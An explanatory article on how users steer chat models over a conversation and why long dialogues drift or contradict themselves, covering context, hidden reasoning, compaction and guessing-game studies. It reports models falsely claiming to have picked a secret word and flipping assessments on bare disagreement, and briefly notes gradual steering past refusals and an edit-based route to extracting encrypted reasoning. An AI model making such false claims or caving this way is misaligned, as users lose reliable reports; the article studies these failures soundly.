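# How users steer a chat model over a conversation, and why long dialogues become inconsistent

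## How a chat model takes part in a conversation

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The user and the model take turns, and each reply depends on what came before it, including the model's own replies. Users can therefore steer the model as they talk to it, on purpose or without noticing. This dependence also causes many of the problems in long conversations, such as answers that contradict each other and instructions that the model gradually stops following.

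A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. The *transcript* is all the messages and replies in one conversation, as the user sees them. The *context* is everything the model receives before it writes a reply: the transcript, hidden instructions, and any other text the software adds. The model works only from the context, which mostly overlaps with the transcript, but the user sees only the transcript.

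### Predicting the next token

Inside every chat model is a large language model, a neural network that predicts text. It handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and emojis. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define such a model as a conditional probability distribution:

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ … wₙ is the context and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Given the text "The capital of France is", the network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with most of the probability on "Paris".

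The network doesn't pick a token. Separate software does that by drawing one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. This step is called sampling. The software adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the slightly longer text, and so on until the reply is finished. So the probability of a whole reply r₁ … rₘ to a context c is a product:

P(r₁ … rₘ | c) = P(r₁ | c) × P(r₂ | c, r₁) × … × P(rₘ | c, r₁ … rₘ₋₁)

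The model conditions on each token it has drawn when it draws all the later ones. If a reply happens to start with "Yes", the model continues from "Yes", even if "No" was nearly as likely. Because the draw is random, the same message at the same point in a conversation can get a different reply on a second try.

### From text predictor to assistant

This procedure doesn't mark whose turn it is to speak. Shanahan and colleagues explain that developers use it to produce a dialogue by adding software that alternates the user's text with the model's, and an opening text that sets the scene. In commercial products, that opening text is the *system prompt*, which contains instructions from the developer or the company. It comes before the conversation, and the user usually can't see it.

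Labels show who wrote each message. OpenAI (2025) published the exact format for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. Special marker tokens open and close each message, and a label at the start names one of five sources: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. (A tool is an outside program, such as a web search, whose results come back as text.) If instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the sources in that order. The developer message contains what most people would call the system prompt.

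In OpenAI's example, a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model receives the question under the label "user", followed by the start of an empty message under the label "assistant", which it fills in. It first writes a short piece of reasoning, in a part of the message that users aren't meant to see, noting that this is simple arithmetic. It then writes the answer and a token that signals the software to stop. When the user next asks, "What about 9 / 2?", the model receives the first question, the first answer, the new question and another empty assistant message. The software has dropped the reasoning from the first turn. The model can interpret "what about" only because its input includes the first question again.

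A network trained only to predict internet text would make a poor assistant. It might also write the user's next question, for example. *Post-training*, the training that follows this first phase, turns the network into an assistant. In one common method, people or another model judge its replies, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Post-training also teaches the network the labels, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss won't work correctly without them. Post-training changes the probabilities, but a finished chat model still produces one token at a time from whatever is in its context. The ranking of sources is also a learned tendency, so it makes some replies more likely than others but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

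### Where the conversation is kept

Unlike a person, a chat model doesn't remember a conversation from one turn to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless", so the earlier messages must be supplied every time. Either the developer's program sends them again with each new message, or OpenAI's servers store them and put them back. The model gets the same text either way, and OpenAI charges for the earlier tokens. On the tenth turn, the context contains the previous nine turns. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this text to a working memory, which can hold up to a million tokens on many of Anthropic's models. System prompts, documents, images and tool descriptions also count towards that limit.

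Other things besides text in the context can look like memory. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) considers each place where an assistant might keep a secret number during a guessing game. The table follows the paper's account, with some details from the companies' documentation.

| Place | How long it lasts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers the network learned in training) | Until the company replaces the model | No user; they are the same for everyone, and a conversation doesn't change them |
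| Transcript | As long as the conversation | The user and the model |
| Cached computation | One request, sometimes longer | No user; it only repeats what the context already determines |
| Hidden reasoning | One turn on many models, longer on some newer ones | The model; users usually get a summary or nothing |
| Long-term memory | Across conversations | The user can inspect it; the model gets what the software inserts |

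The cache is the easiest of these to misunderstand. As the network processes a text, it computes for each token two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when it processes later tokens. Computing them is expensive, so the software holds on to them in the memory of the graphics chip, and may reuse them when the next message arrives. This looks like a place where a model could keep a thought to itself. But the keys and values at position i depend on the tokens up to that point and on the weights θ, and on nothing else:

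(kᵢ, vᵢ) = f(w₁ … wᵢ ; θ)

The weights are fixed, and the only random step is when the software draws a token, which it then adds to the text. If the cache is lost, the software can rebuild it from the same tokens and get the same probabilities for the next token, apart from rounding. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that a number the model "decides" on without writing it down therefore leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware.

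The network could lean towards a particular number before writing anything, but that lean isn't a recorded choice. It results from the tokens and the weights, so the network would compute it again from the same text, and the draw could still produce a different number.

Hidden reasoning, by contrast, consists of tokens that the model wrote. Whether it carries over to the next turn depends on the model. By default, OpenAI returns earlier reasoning to its GPT-5.6 models but not to older ones. Anthropic keeps it for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models in those two lines, and removes it for their predecessors. Where a company keeps the reasoning, the model has a private record across turns, but that record contains only what the model wrote there and can become unusable. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the newest Claude models can use earlier reasoning only if the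 system prompt, the tools and every message before it are unchanged and the model now answering can read it. A developer who rewrites an early message gets an error, or can choose to continue without the reasoning that came after it. In a help-centre notice of the same name, Anthropic explains that people trying to copy its models had a way to make Claude print its encrypted reasoning by editing the conversation that preceded it.

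The "thinking" that some users see on screen may not be in the model's own words. Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, the Chinese edition of its guide to extended thinking, states that for Claude 4 models a different model writes the summary shown to users, and that the model doing the thinking does not receive it. Reasoning can also continue after the answer begins. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since October 2026 GPT-6 can start answering in ChatGPT while it is still working and add further findings afterwards.

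Long-term memory also works through the context. ChatGPT saves facts about a user and insights from past chats, and the software can add some of them to the context of a later conversation, so a new chat doesn't always start blank. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that companies designed these memory stores for personal facts, so they're poorly suited to tracking the state of a particular conversation.

### Regenerating, editing and branching

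Each reply is sampled from many possible replies. Shanahan and colleagues picture the possibilities as a tree that splits at every token, in which an ordinary conversation follows a single path from the root. When a user presses "regenerate", the model goes back to an earlier fork and samples again from the same context. Editing an old message also goes back to an earlier fork, but the model then continues from the changed text. Each of the resulting continuations is a *branch*.

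Several products let users keep multiple branches of a conversation. In GitHub's coding assistant, users can switch between versions of a message and its reply (*Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat*, 2025). OpenAI added a branching command to ChatGPT on 4 September 2025. The command starts a new chat from any chosen message and leaves the original chat unchanged (Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT just quietly rolled out a game-changing upgrade*).

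The model's context contains only the branch that leads to the current message. The user remembers the other branches, but unless long-term memory carries something over, the model has no record that, for example, the user has already tried the question four times and disliked the answers.

### When a conversation outgrows the context

A context has a maximum size, which long conversations can reach. If a developer sends too much text, Anthropic's interface returns an error. Chat products can avoid this by dropping the oldest messages as new ones come in. Both companies also offer *compaction*, which replaces older turns with a summary.

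OpenAI lets developers set a threshold for the length of the context, which is 200,000 tokens in its sample code. When the context passes it, the server condenses the earlier turns into an encrypted item, and the model continues from that item instead of those turns. OpenAI describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so neither the user nor the developer can check what went into it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version that summarises only the older turns and keeps the last few turns word for word. Developers can also write their own instructions for summarising, in case the standard summary drops something needed later, such as a fact or the tone the model had been using.

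When a summary replaces earlier messages in the model's context, the user's screen may stay the same. The user can still scroll up and read the exact wording of a request from two hours ago, but the model has only the summary's version.

### When the context isn't what anyone intended

The differences between transcript and context described so far are deliberate, but others are accidental. Some of the deliberate ones are minor. For certain Claude models, for example, Anthropic's interface adds notes that no user or developer wrote, showing how much room is left in the context.

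Many applications reach a model through translation software, which converts conversations from one company's format to another's, so that a program built for Claude can use Google's Gemini instead. To test how well these translators preserve information, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, sent each of 51 sample requests in Anthropic's format through 14 translation routes, using five open-source translators. The software refused 29 of the 714 attempts. In 127 of the other 685 (18.5%), the translator lost or altered information about instructions, roles or tools that the receiving format could have carried, even though the output passed the format checks and came without any warning.

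The samples were artificial, so the figure does not estimate the rate in real traffic. Seven recorded requests from coding assistants, sent through the same 14 routes, gave a lower rate of 4 in 98. However, the automatic checker probably misses more faults than it wrongly reports, since it caught only 95 of the 125 faults that the researchers had planted and raised 2 false alarms over 100 harmless changes.

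One experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how losing an instruction in translation can change a model's behaviour. After a model has listed some files, the surrounding program inserts a system instruction saying that the command tool is now disabled, and the user asks the model to delete a file. Of six translator set-ups, two passed the instruction on intact, two stopped with an error, and one deleted the instruction without reporting it. The sixth kept the text but relabelled it as a message from the user, which gives it a lower rank. One Gemini model refused to use the tool in all 11 cases when the instruction was in place, and in none when it was deleted. Relabelling did less harm, and refusals remained in five of the six combinations of model and position tested. Some losses don't matter for the task at hand. On 100 school mathematics problems, translation made no detectable difference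 to accuracy.

Replies can also be corrupted on the way back from the model. Of 558 translated reply streams, 203 caused an error or silently garbled the message in at least one of OpenAI's official programming libraries. If an application stores a garbled reply, it will send that version back on the next turn under the label "assistant", and the model will continue from words it never produced.

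## How users steer a conversation

Users can steer a chat model because it works only from its context. *Steering* means changing the model's later replies, deliberately or not, through what the user says in the conversation. For example, a user might ask for shorter answers, or might type everything in lower case and get chattier replies without meaning to.

Retraining a model changes its weights, and so affects every later conversation with that model. *Activation steering*, which researchers often just call "steering", doesn't change the weights. It changes the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used a common method for this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They ran a model on two contrasting sets of text, averaged its activations over each set, and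 subtracted one average from the other to get a direction d. When the model then processed new text, they replaced an activation v with v + m·d, where m sets the strength of the steering. These changes don't appear in the transcript, and ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude can't access the activations.

Users can steer a chat model only with words, which give less exact control than a numerical setting. *DIAL* (2026), a paper by researchers in Singapore and at MIT, opens with a user who asks for a short explanation of vaccines, gets one that is far too short, and replies "Not this short!!!" The researchers trained a small add-on that edits the model's activations, with a numerical setting for how strongly the model should follow an instruction. They rated how strongly replies expressed a requested concept, such as "Shakespeare", on a scale from 0 to 2. As they raised the setting from 0.5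 to 2, the rating rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42. They didn't get fine control when they instead put the number in the prompt and asked the model to follow the instruction to that degree.

### The moves available to a user

| Move | What it does to the context | Does the user do it knowingly? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding detail | Adds a narrower version of the request | Yes |
| Correcting | Adds a message that conflicts with earlier text, which stays | Yes |
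| Proposing and withdrawing | Adds the proposal, then its withdrawal; both stay | Yes, but the user may think of the proposal as gone |
| Praising or objecting | Adds a verdict on the last reply, often with no new request | Often not meant as an instruction |
| Setting a tone or role | Adds an instruction, or simply a way of writing | The instruction, yes; the way of writing, often no |
| Giving examples | Adds samples of what the user wants | Yes, but not for every feature of the samples |
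| Restating | Adds a second copy of a request, nearer to the next reply | Yes |
| Editing | Replaces an old message and drops everything after it from this branch | Yes |
| Regenerating | Removes the last reply and draws another from the same text | Yes |
| Starting again | Removes the whole transcript; the system prompt and any saved memories stay | Yes |

Unless users edit a message, regenerate a reply or start again, the text they are trying to get away from stays in the model's context. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students' ChatGPT logs, includes the correction "no i mean without using boolean". After that message, the context contained a request that didn't mention booleans, a reply that used them, and an objection. If the student had instead edited the original request to rule out booleans, the model would have received the same requirement without the failed attempt.

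Regenerating a response gives the model no new information. It helps when the model usually gets the task right and happened to fail, but it doesn't clarify an unclear request.

Users can steer a model without noticing, most easily through their examples and tone. Someone who pastes in two product descriptions to show the right vocabulary also shows the model how long a description should be, how many adjectives to use and whether to end with an exclamation mark. Some users also steer gradually and deliberately to get a model past its refusals.

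### Weighing up what kind of conversation this is

Nobody asked for chattier replies in the lower-case example, so why would the model produce them? A common explanation borrows from Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of updating probabilities as evidence comes in. To predict the next word of a text, it helps to know what kind of text it is. After training on many kinds, a model acts as if it were weighing hypotheses z about the conversation it is in. With t₁ … tₙ for the turns so far:

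P(z | t₁ … tₙ) ∝ P(z) × P(t₁ … tₙ | z)

P(z) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone has written anything, which comes from training. The second factor is the likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis predicts the turns so far. The next reply r is then a blend of what each hypothesis would produce, weighted by how probable each has become:

P(r | t₁ … tₙ) = Σ P(r | z, t₁ … tₙ) × P(z | t₁ … tₙ)

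If the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of a formal register over a casual one, the casual hypothesis starts at 5%. The user then sends three casual messages, each three times as likely under the casual hypothesis as under the formal one. Together they multiply the odds of casual by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which makes them 27 to 19 in favour of casual, or about 59%. The probability rises from 5% to 14%, 32% and 59% over the three messages, and two more like them would raise it to 81% and 93%. The change is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. A user who sees the tone shift after the third message may look for the cause in that message, but each of the first two multiplied the odds by the same factor.

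The model's own replies also count as evidence about the register, because they join the context. Suppose that three in four replies look casual under the casual hypothesis, and one in four under the formal hypothesis. If the casual hypothesis has a probability of 59%, the next reply has a 54% chance of looking casual. A casual-looking reply raises the probability of the casual hypothesis to 81%, and a formal-looking one lowers it to 32%. Two continuations of the same transcript can therefore diverge after one sampled reply, even if the user typed the same words in both.

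These numbers are invented, but Bigelow and colleagues tested the underlying idea. They used questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", with statements that a certain personality would accept or reject, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. They filled a model's context with up to 128 such questions, laid out as a chat, each with the answer that fitted the personality. Then they measured how probable the fitting answer was for a new question. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and they repeated the work on two others of similar size. The probability followed the S-shaped path that the Bayesian account predicts, and this formula described it:

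log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the prior in log odds, N is the number of examples, and γ is the weight of each. The last term represents activation steering, where m is its strength and a is a constant. On this account, activation steering acts like a change to the prior, conversation adds evidence, and the two effects add up. The formula also predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths that the researchers had left out of the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98. This is more impressive than the fit itself, because an S-curve with four adjustable numbers can fit many patterns.

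The exponent α corrects the simple example above, because evidence accumulated more slowly than the number of examples, and the fiftieth example added less than the first. If α were 0.5, three casual messages would count as √3, or about 1.7, and the casual register would be at 26% instead of 59%. It would take eight messages instead of three to pass 50%.

These results are for a choice between two options, with every example pointing the same way and a one-word answer. The researchers also wrote the model's side of the conversation, which users normally don't, and they fitted the formula to averages, not to single replies. In an ordinary conversation, the evidence is mixed and nobody can list the hypotheses, let alone their priors, so the Bayesian account is only qualitative. It helps explain why small cues add up, but it can't be used to predict at which message the model's behavior will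 change in a given chat. A good fit also doesn't mean that the network performs this calculation internally.

### How people make sure they have understood each other

The Bayesian account covers only the model's side of the conversation. The user also has to find out whether the model understood the request as intended, and people have well-practised ways of doing this with each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) calls this process grounding. It adds to two people's *common ground*, which is what they know, believe and assume together.

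"Grounding in Communication" gives a recorded example in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara answers "no". On the paper's account, Alan hasn't asked his question just by saying the words. A contribution has two phases: one person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. Barbara's query shows that she hasn't yet understood the question, and her "no" shows that she now has. People need to understand each other only well enough for what they are doing, so they repeat a phone number digit by digit but let a vague remark in gossip pass.

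People look for positive evidence that they have been understood and don't just wait for signs of trouble. They get this evidence from nods and "uh huh", from the other person's continued attention, and from a next turn that fits. They also try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often offer a rough description and let the listener help fix it instead of working out a perfect one alone.

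The medium determines which of these methods people can use. Clark and Brennan point out that people writing letters and email can reread and revise, but they can't nod, and changing speakers takes more effort, so they try to do more in each turn. Chatting with a model is similar in many ways. The user gets no "uh huh" halfway through a long request, only a complete reply afterward. Between people, a reply that fits is good evidence of understanding. This evidence is unreliable with a chat model, because training has made the model likely to produce a fluent, relevant-looking answer to almost anything, including a request it has misunderstood.

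In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for grounding in logs from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They compared these logs with MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human annotators' labels.

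Repairs ("I meant JavaScript") and reformulations made up about 23% of users' messages to the chat models, compared with 7% of messages to the human assistants. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users asked follow-up questions about 16 times as often as the models did, but only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants did. The tasks differ across the three collections, which may explain some of these gaps.

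The models asked for clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as the people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ. One of the paper's main findings, that models were three times less likely than humans to ask, is based on a comparison with the models' own users, who asked in 6% of turns and had far more to repair.

Misunderstandings also tend to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% if the user's previous message had also dealt with one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding. That may be right, but a hard task or a vague user would produce the same pattern without the first failure causing the second. Some users abandon the conversation and start a new one. Among people with several WildChat sessions, 10.7% of sessions began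 with the user repairing or rewording an instruction from the previous half hour.

Models might do better if they asked users more questions. Shaikh and colleagues collected 1,740 real opening messages, some of them missing essential information, such as code with no question attached. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 asked a suitable question in only about 2% of the cases that seemed to call for one. In a further test, when a second model predicted trouble, the researchers added an instruction to ask a question. With this help, a small Llama model's overall score rose to 54%, compared with an average of 23% for the unaided models.

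But asking clarifying questions has a drawback that such a score doesn't capture. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment with 180 participants, people wrote follow-up requests in 40% of trials when the model had first asked clarifying questions, and in 54% when it hadn't. Equally many replies contained an error in both conditions, but after clarifying questions, participants agreed with the faulty paragraph more often (66% against 57%) and named the error in their follow-up less often (30% against 38%). The questions seem to have made people trust the answer more than they should have.

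### What users do after a poor reply

Users often correct the model during a conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in about a hundred conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, where people mostly compare models. A message counted as feedback if the user reworded a request, pointed out an error (with or without the correction), asked for something missing, or praised the reply, though praise was rare. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

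These rates are far above Shaikh and colleagues' 23%, even though both teams used WildChat. Much of the gap probably comes from their different definitions. Shaikh and colleagues treat "Can you make it longer?" as a sign that the conversation is going well, while Liu, Zhang and Choi count a request for something missing as negative feedback. Both readings are reasonable, and it's often impossible to tell from the words alone which is right.

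Users' corrections worked only moderately well. Liu, Zhang and Choi took LMSYS exchanges in which the user had complained, and used an automatic scoring model to compare the replies before and after the complaint. Even when the scorer took the complaint into account, it scored the second reply higher in just 58% of cases. They then gave a stronger model the first request, the failed reply and the complaint, and asked for a better answer. This answer beat the one the same model gave when it saw only the first request just 48% of the time. The complaint showed what the user wanted, but the prompt also included the failed reply, and on balance the extra text didn't help. These figures are rough because a model did the scoring.

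Some corrections work better than others. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim (2024) asked people to find replies that had disappointed them in their own recent conversations with GPT-3.5, and to rate from 1 to 10 how well their next message had dealt with the problem. After filtering, the data covered 94 users and 377 replies.

| What the user did next | Share of responses | Average effectiveness |
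|---|---|---|
| Spelled out the intent (detail, context, format, tone) | 38.4% | 6.04 |
| Nothing | 34.4% | – |
| Pointed out or corrected an error | 15.3% | 4.19 |
| Repeated the prompt or asked for "more" | 9.4% | 4.04 |
| Changed or split the task | 2.5% | 5.17 |

In the end 72% of the disappointments stayed unresolved, a figure that includes the third or so in which the user didn't try anything. Adding detail had the best results, but users chose their moves to suit the problem. They mostly pointed out errors when the facts were wrong, and GPT-3.5 may have been unable to give the right ones. The table therefore doesn't prove that a user who pointed out an error would have done better by adding detail. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the failure rate is probably more out of date than the ranking of the moves.

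The number of corrections is a poor guide to how a conversation went. *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected conversations and users' judgements of them, found at least one follow-up in 61.5% of conversations. Failed conversations averaged 6.11 user messages, compared with 3.12 in successful ones, as one would expect if people keep trying when things go badly. But one participant sent 16 follow-ups, rated the conversation 4 out of 5, and noted separately that about a tenth of the content was inaccurate. The user had tolerated the errors without mentioning them to the model, so the transcript showed no sign of a problem.

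Long conversations also make it hard for users to keep track of what they have asked for. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that does some of this for them. A language model extracts the user's goals from each message, merges them with earlier ones, and checks each new reply against the list. The interface shows which goals the reply met or ignored, with an explanation and examples from the text. In a writing task with 20 participants, people using it spent less time and effort to reach their goals than people with a plain chat window, and tried new ways of phrasing their requests when the model had missed something. The model's checks can be wrong, but they give users a kind of evidence that an ordinary chat reply doesn't.

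### How long a request lasts

Users often have to repeat themselves. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) collected 96 examples of corrections that 12 heavy users kept retyping. The researchers then designed buttons that send a common correction with one click. Because the participants were chosen for their heavy use, the study can't show how common the problem is, but an experiment published in October 2026 shows how large the effect can be.

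In that experiment, *DIAL* turned sets of ten separate requests into ten-turn conversations with a small open model, keeping every reply in the context. It asked for a concept or style either in the first message only or in every message. Two other language models rated how strongly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

| How the researchers asked for the concept | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
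|---|---|---|---|
| In the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| In every message | – | – | 1.27 |
| By editing activations throughout | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

With no request, the rating at turn 10 was 0.16, so a request made once had lost nearly all its effect by then, even though its full text was still in the context. Repeating the request kept most of the effect. Editing activations at every token, without repeating the request, kept more of the effect than asking once but less than asking every time.

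The researchers attribute the decline to the model paying less attention to an instruction as the conversation grows. But more than half of the effect disappeared between the first reply and the second, when the conversation was still short, which suggests that there is another cause as well. The model may have treated the request as applying to only one answer, just as a person asked to answer one question in the style of Shakespeare might answer the next, unrelated question normally. On the Bayesian picture, each plain reply would then be further evidence that the conversation is a plain one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't compare a request for one reply with a request that explicitly covered the whole conversation.

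## What counts as an inconsistent conversation, shown with guessing games

If a user asks for a Shakespearean style and the model drops it after one reply, the model has failed to follow the request only if the user meant the style to last. Judging whether a conversation has become inconsistent therefore requires a record of what each side has said and what still holds. Logicians and philosophers have described such a record in two main ways.

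In 1970 the logician Charles Hamblin gave each speaker in a dialogue a *commitment store*, a running list of the statements the speaker has made and not taken back. To stay consistent, a speaker may add only statements that don't contradict the ones already there. De Brabanter and Dendale, in *Commitment*, trace the idea through linguistics and stress that a commitment isn't a belief, since people are committed to what they say even when they don't believe it. The idea suits chat models because one can show that a model has contradicted itself without settling whether it believes anything.

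In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis compares a conversation to a baseball game, where the score determines which moves are correct and each move changes the score. The score of a conversation includes what the speakers take for granted, any plan they are making, and which actions are currently allowed. A batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of four has broken the rules, but a conversation tends to adjust so that the latest remark becomes acceptable. Lewis imagines two people planning to steal plutonium. If one says "Then you drive the getaway car up to the side gate", the plan now includes a getaway car, unless the other person objects. Similarly, if a model writes "since your budget is £500" and the user doesn't object, later replies can build on that figure.

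The two views are compatible. *Scorekeeping* (2018) describes a person who asserts something as both offering it as shared information and committing to it.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

An *inconsistent state* is a point in a conversation where the model's statements and actions can't all fit one set of facts, commitments and *active requirements*. Active requirements are requests from the user that still hold. The relevant facts are about the conversation itself, such as what the model has chosen or done. A model that names the wrong capital of Australia has made an error, but it becomes inconsistent only if it also names the right one. *Inconsistent dialogue responses and how to recover from them* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes statements that conflict with an outside source from statements that conflict with each other. The supermarket example below comes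 from the paper's instructions to annotators.

| Kind | Example | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | A speaker went to the supermarket yesterday, and later hasn't left home for four days | Two statements |
| False claim about a hidden choice | "I've thought of a word", when the model hasn't fixed one | A statement and what actually happened |
| Acting on a withdrawn requirement | The user asks for French, then asks to go back to English, and the next reply is in French | An action and the current requests |
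| Unexplained change of opinion | The model calls a plan risky, the user says "I disagree", and the model calls it safe | Two opinions, with no new fact or argument between them |
| Drift | The user asks for two-sentence answers, and by turn 15 the model is writing long paragraphs | A reply and a request that nobody withdrew |

Lewis's point about adjustment helps explain why users easily miss a false claim about a hidden choice. Once the model has said that it has a word and the user has guessed a letter, both sides treat the word as existing. Some remarks become true this way, as when the right person says "I name this ship" and the ship then has that name. But nobody can pick a word just by saying that they have picked one.

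When a user withdraws a request, the request no longer applies, but it stays in the transcript. Bussière-Caraes et al. point out that a retraction can't undo the original utterance, and that the other speaker can sometimes refuse the retraction, for example after accepting a bet. A user doesn't need the model's agreement to drop an ordinary request.

Drift is gradual, so it often has no clear starting point. Two readers might disagree by ten turns about when a model stopped following a request to "keep it friendly", though they could find the first reply that broke a two-sentence limit.

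### Justified revisions and harmless differences

Consistency sometimes requires a change of position. In an example from *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999), a speaker claims never to answer questions, confirms that this is their answer to the question, and has to retreat to "Well, sometimes". In one of Hamblin's systems, a speaker committed to both S and not-S must withdraw one of them as soon as the other speaker demands it. A revision is justified if the speaker takes back the earlier statement and something in the conversation supports the change, such as a new fact or a better argument.

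Withdrawing one statement can also mean withdrawing others. In another of Krabbe's examples, Peter argues that the good skating weather will last because John says the almanac says so. When Olga doubts the almanac, Peter drops that argument and cites weather reports instead. Olga then asks whether John is reliable, but this no longer matters because Peter relied on John only for the argument he dropped. Similarly, a model that corrects a figure but keeps the total it calculated from that figure has only partly revised its answer.

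Krabbe adds that a speaker who gives in doesn't have to explain why. That's reasonable in a debate, where giving in means losing. But a user who asks a model to assess a plan wants to rely on the assessment. If the model reverses it after the user says only "I disagree", the user can't rely much on either version, even if the model takes back the first one.

Research datasets sometimes label revisions as contradictions. Zhang and colleagues had annotators write inconsistent continuations for 27,180 Chinese dialogues. In the paper's lead example, a fan of an athlete hears rumours of scandals and likes her less. This is labelled as a conflict, although the speaker gives a reason for the change. A model trained to avoid everything with that label might also learn not to revise what it has said when it should.

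Branches of a conversation can differ without being inconsistent. If a user asks for a name for a cat and regenerates the reply, "Juniper" in one branch doesn't conflict with "Biscuit" in the other, because neither branch contains the other's reply. But the branches share everything before the fork, so if the model had already said that it had a name in mind, at most one of the two replies can be that name.

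### Twenty questions and the regenerate button

Shanahan and colleagues apply this fact to the game of twenty questions. The user asks the model to think of an object without naming it, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and remember it, but they argue that the model doesn't pick one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and each one rules out some of the remaining objects.

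To test this, the user gives up and asks what the object was. The model names something that fits all its answers. When the user regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, which shouldn't happen if it had fixed an object at the start. Each version of the conversation is free of contradictions, and the only false statement is the model's claim to have thought of an object. Shanahan and colleagues use the unchosen object as an analogy for a model's character.

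Shanahan and colleagues present this as an argument and report no trials. Different answers are strong evidence against a fixed choice, but identical answers don't prove there was one, since the model may just strongly favour one object. They also note that a model could easily make a real choice by writing the object down, either in a monologue the user can't see or in code in the visible dialogue.

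### A theorem about secrets

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this argument into a theorem. It has four ingredients:

- **The task.** Before play starts, the host privately chooses a secret s from a set D. At turn t the user sends a message xₜ, and the rules R determine the correct reply, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where Hₜ₋₁ is the transcript so far. In Hangman, the rules determine where a guessed letter appears in the word.
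- **The host.** It draws each reply yₜ from a distribution that depends only on the transcript and the new message: yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ).
- **Secrecy.** Until the rules alone settle the answer, at least one other secret must still fit the transcript.
- **Consistency.** Every reply must be the correct one for a single fixed secret.

The theorem states that no such host can guarantee both secrecy and consistency.

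A game that Baldelli and colleagues played with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025 shows how the proof works. In the first turn, the summary of the model's hidden reasoning gave the secret word as GALAXY, and the user saw six blanks. The user then asked whether there was an A. The correct reply is to put an A in the second and fourth places if the word is GALAXY, but to say no if it is JUNGLE. The visible transcript is the same for both words, so a host that works only from the transcript has the same probability of saying no for both, even if it samples its replies at random. To always reply correctly, it would need that probability to be 0 for GALAXY and 1 for JUNGLE, which is impossible.

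Gemini told the user there was no A, and the word in its reasoning summary was now JUNGLE. A user who couldn't see the summary would have had no reason to complain, since JUNGLE fits six blanks and has no A.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also responded that they had a word and answered the guess. All three models later responded that they had no stored word, but this is weak evidence about what they could report unprompted, because the question included an instruction to admit it if they couldn't see the word in the conversation.

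### What the proof leaves out

The proof compares two situations with the same transcript but different secrets, and it assumes that both are possible. But suppose a model always derives PLANET from the opening message "Let's play Hangman". It stores nothing, so at each turn it works out PLANET again and gives the correct reply for that word, while the player sees only blanks and letters that also fit other words. This model uses only the transcript and meets both conditions as Baldelli and colleagues define them.

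The theorem as stated is therefore too strong. It needs the further premise that the host can't recompute its choice from the transcript. This is true if, for example, the host chose the word at random and kept no record of it. The proof then works, because the same transcript could have occurred with either word.

Real models tend towards this kind of recomputation. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secrets, the larger gpt-oss model most often named "planet" and the smaller one "python". But a strong preference isn't enough, because the model has to arrive at the same word on every turn. A recomputable secret is also easy to find out. The user could open a second chat, send the same opening message, ask for the word, and use it to win the first game.

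The theorem doesn't apply if a company keeps a model's hidden reasoning between turns, because the replies no longer depend on the transcript alone. A model that wrote "the word is GALAXY" in its reasoning could read it on the next turn. But if a model says it has chosen a word without any reasoning, there is no record of the word to keep, and GPT-5.1 showed no reasoning in the Hangman game.

### Testing for a secret by forking the game

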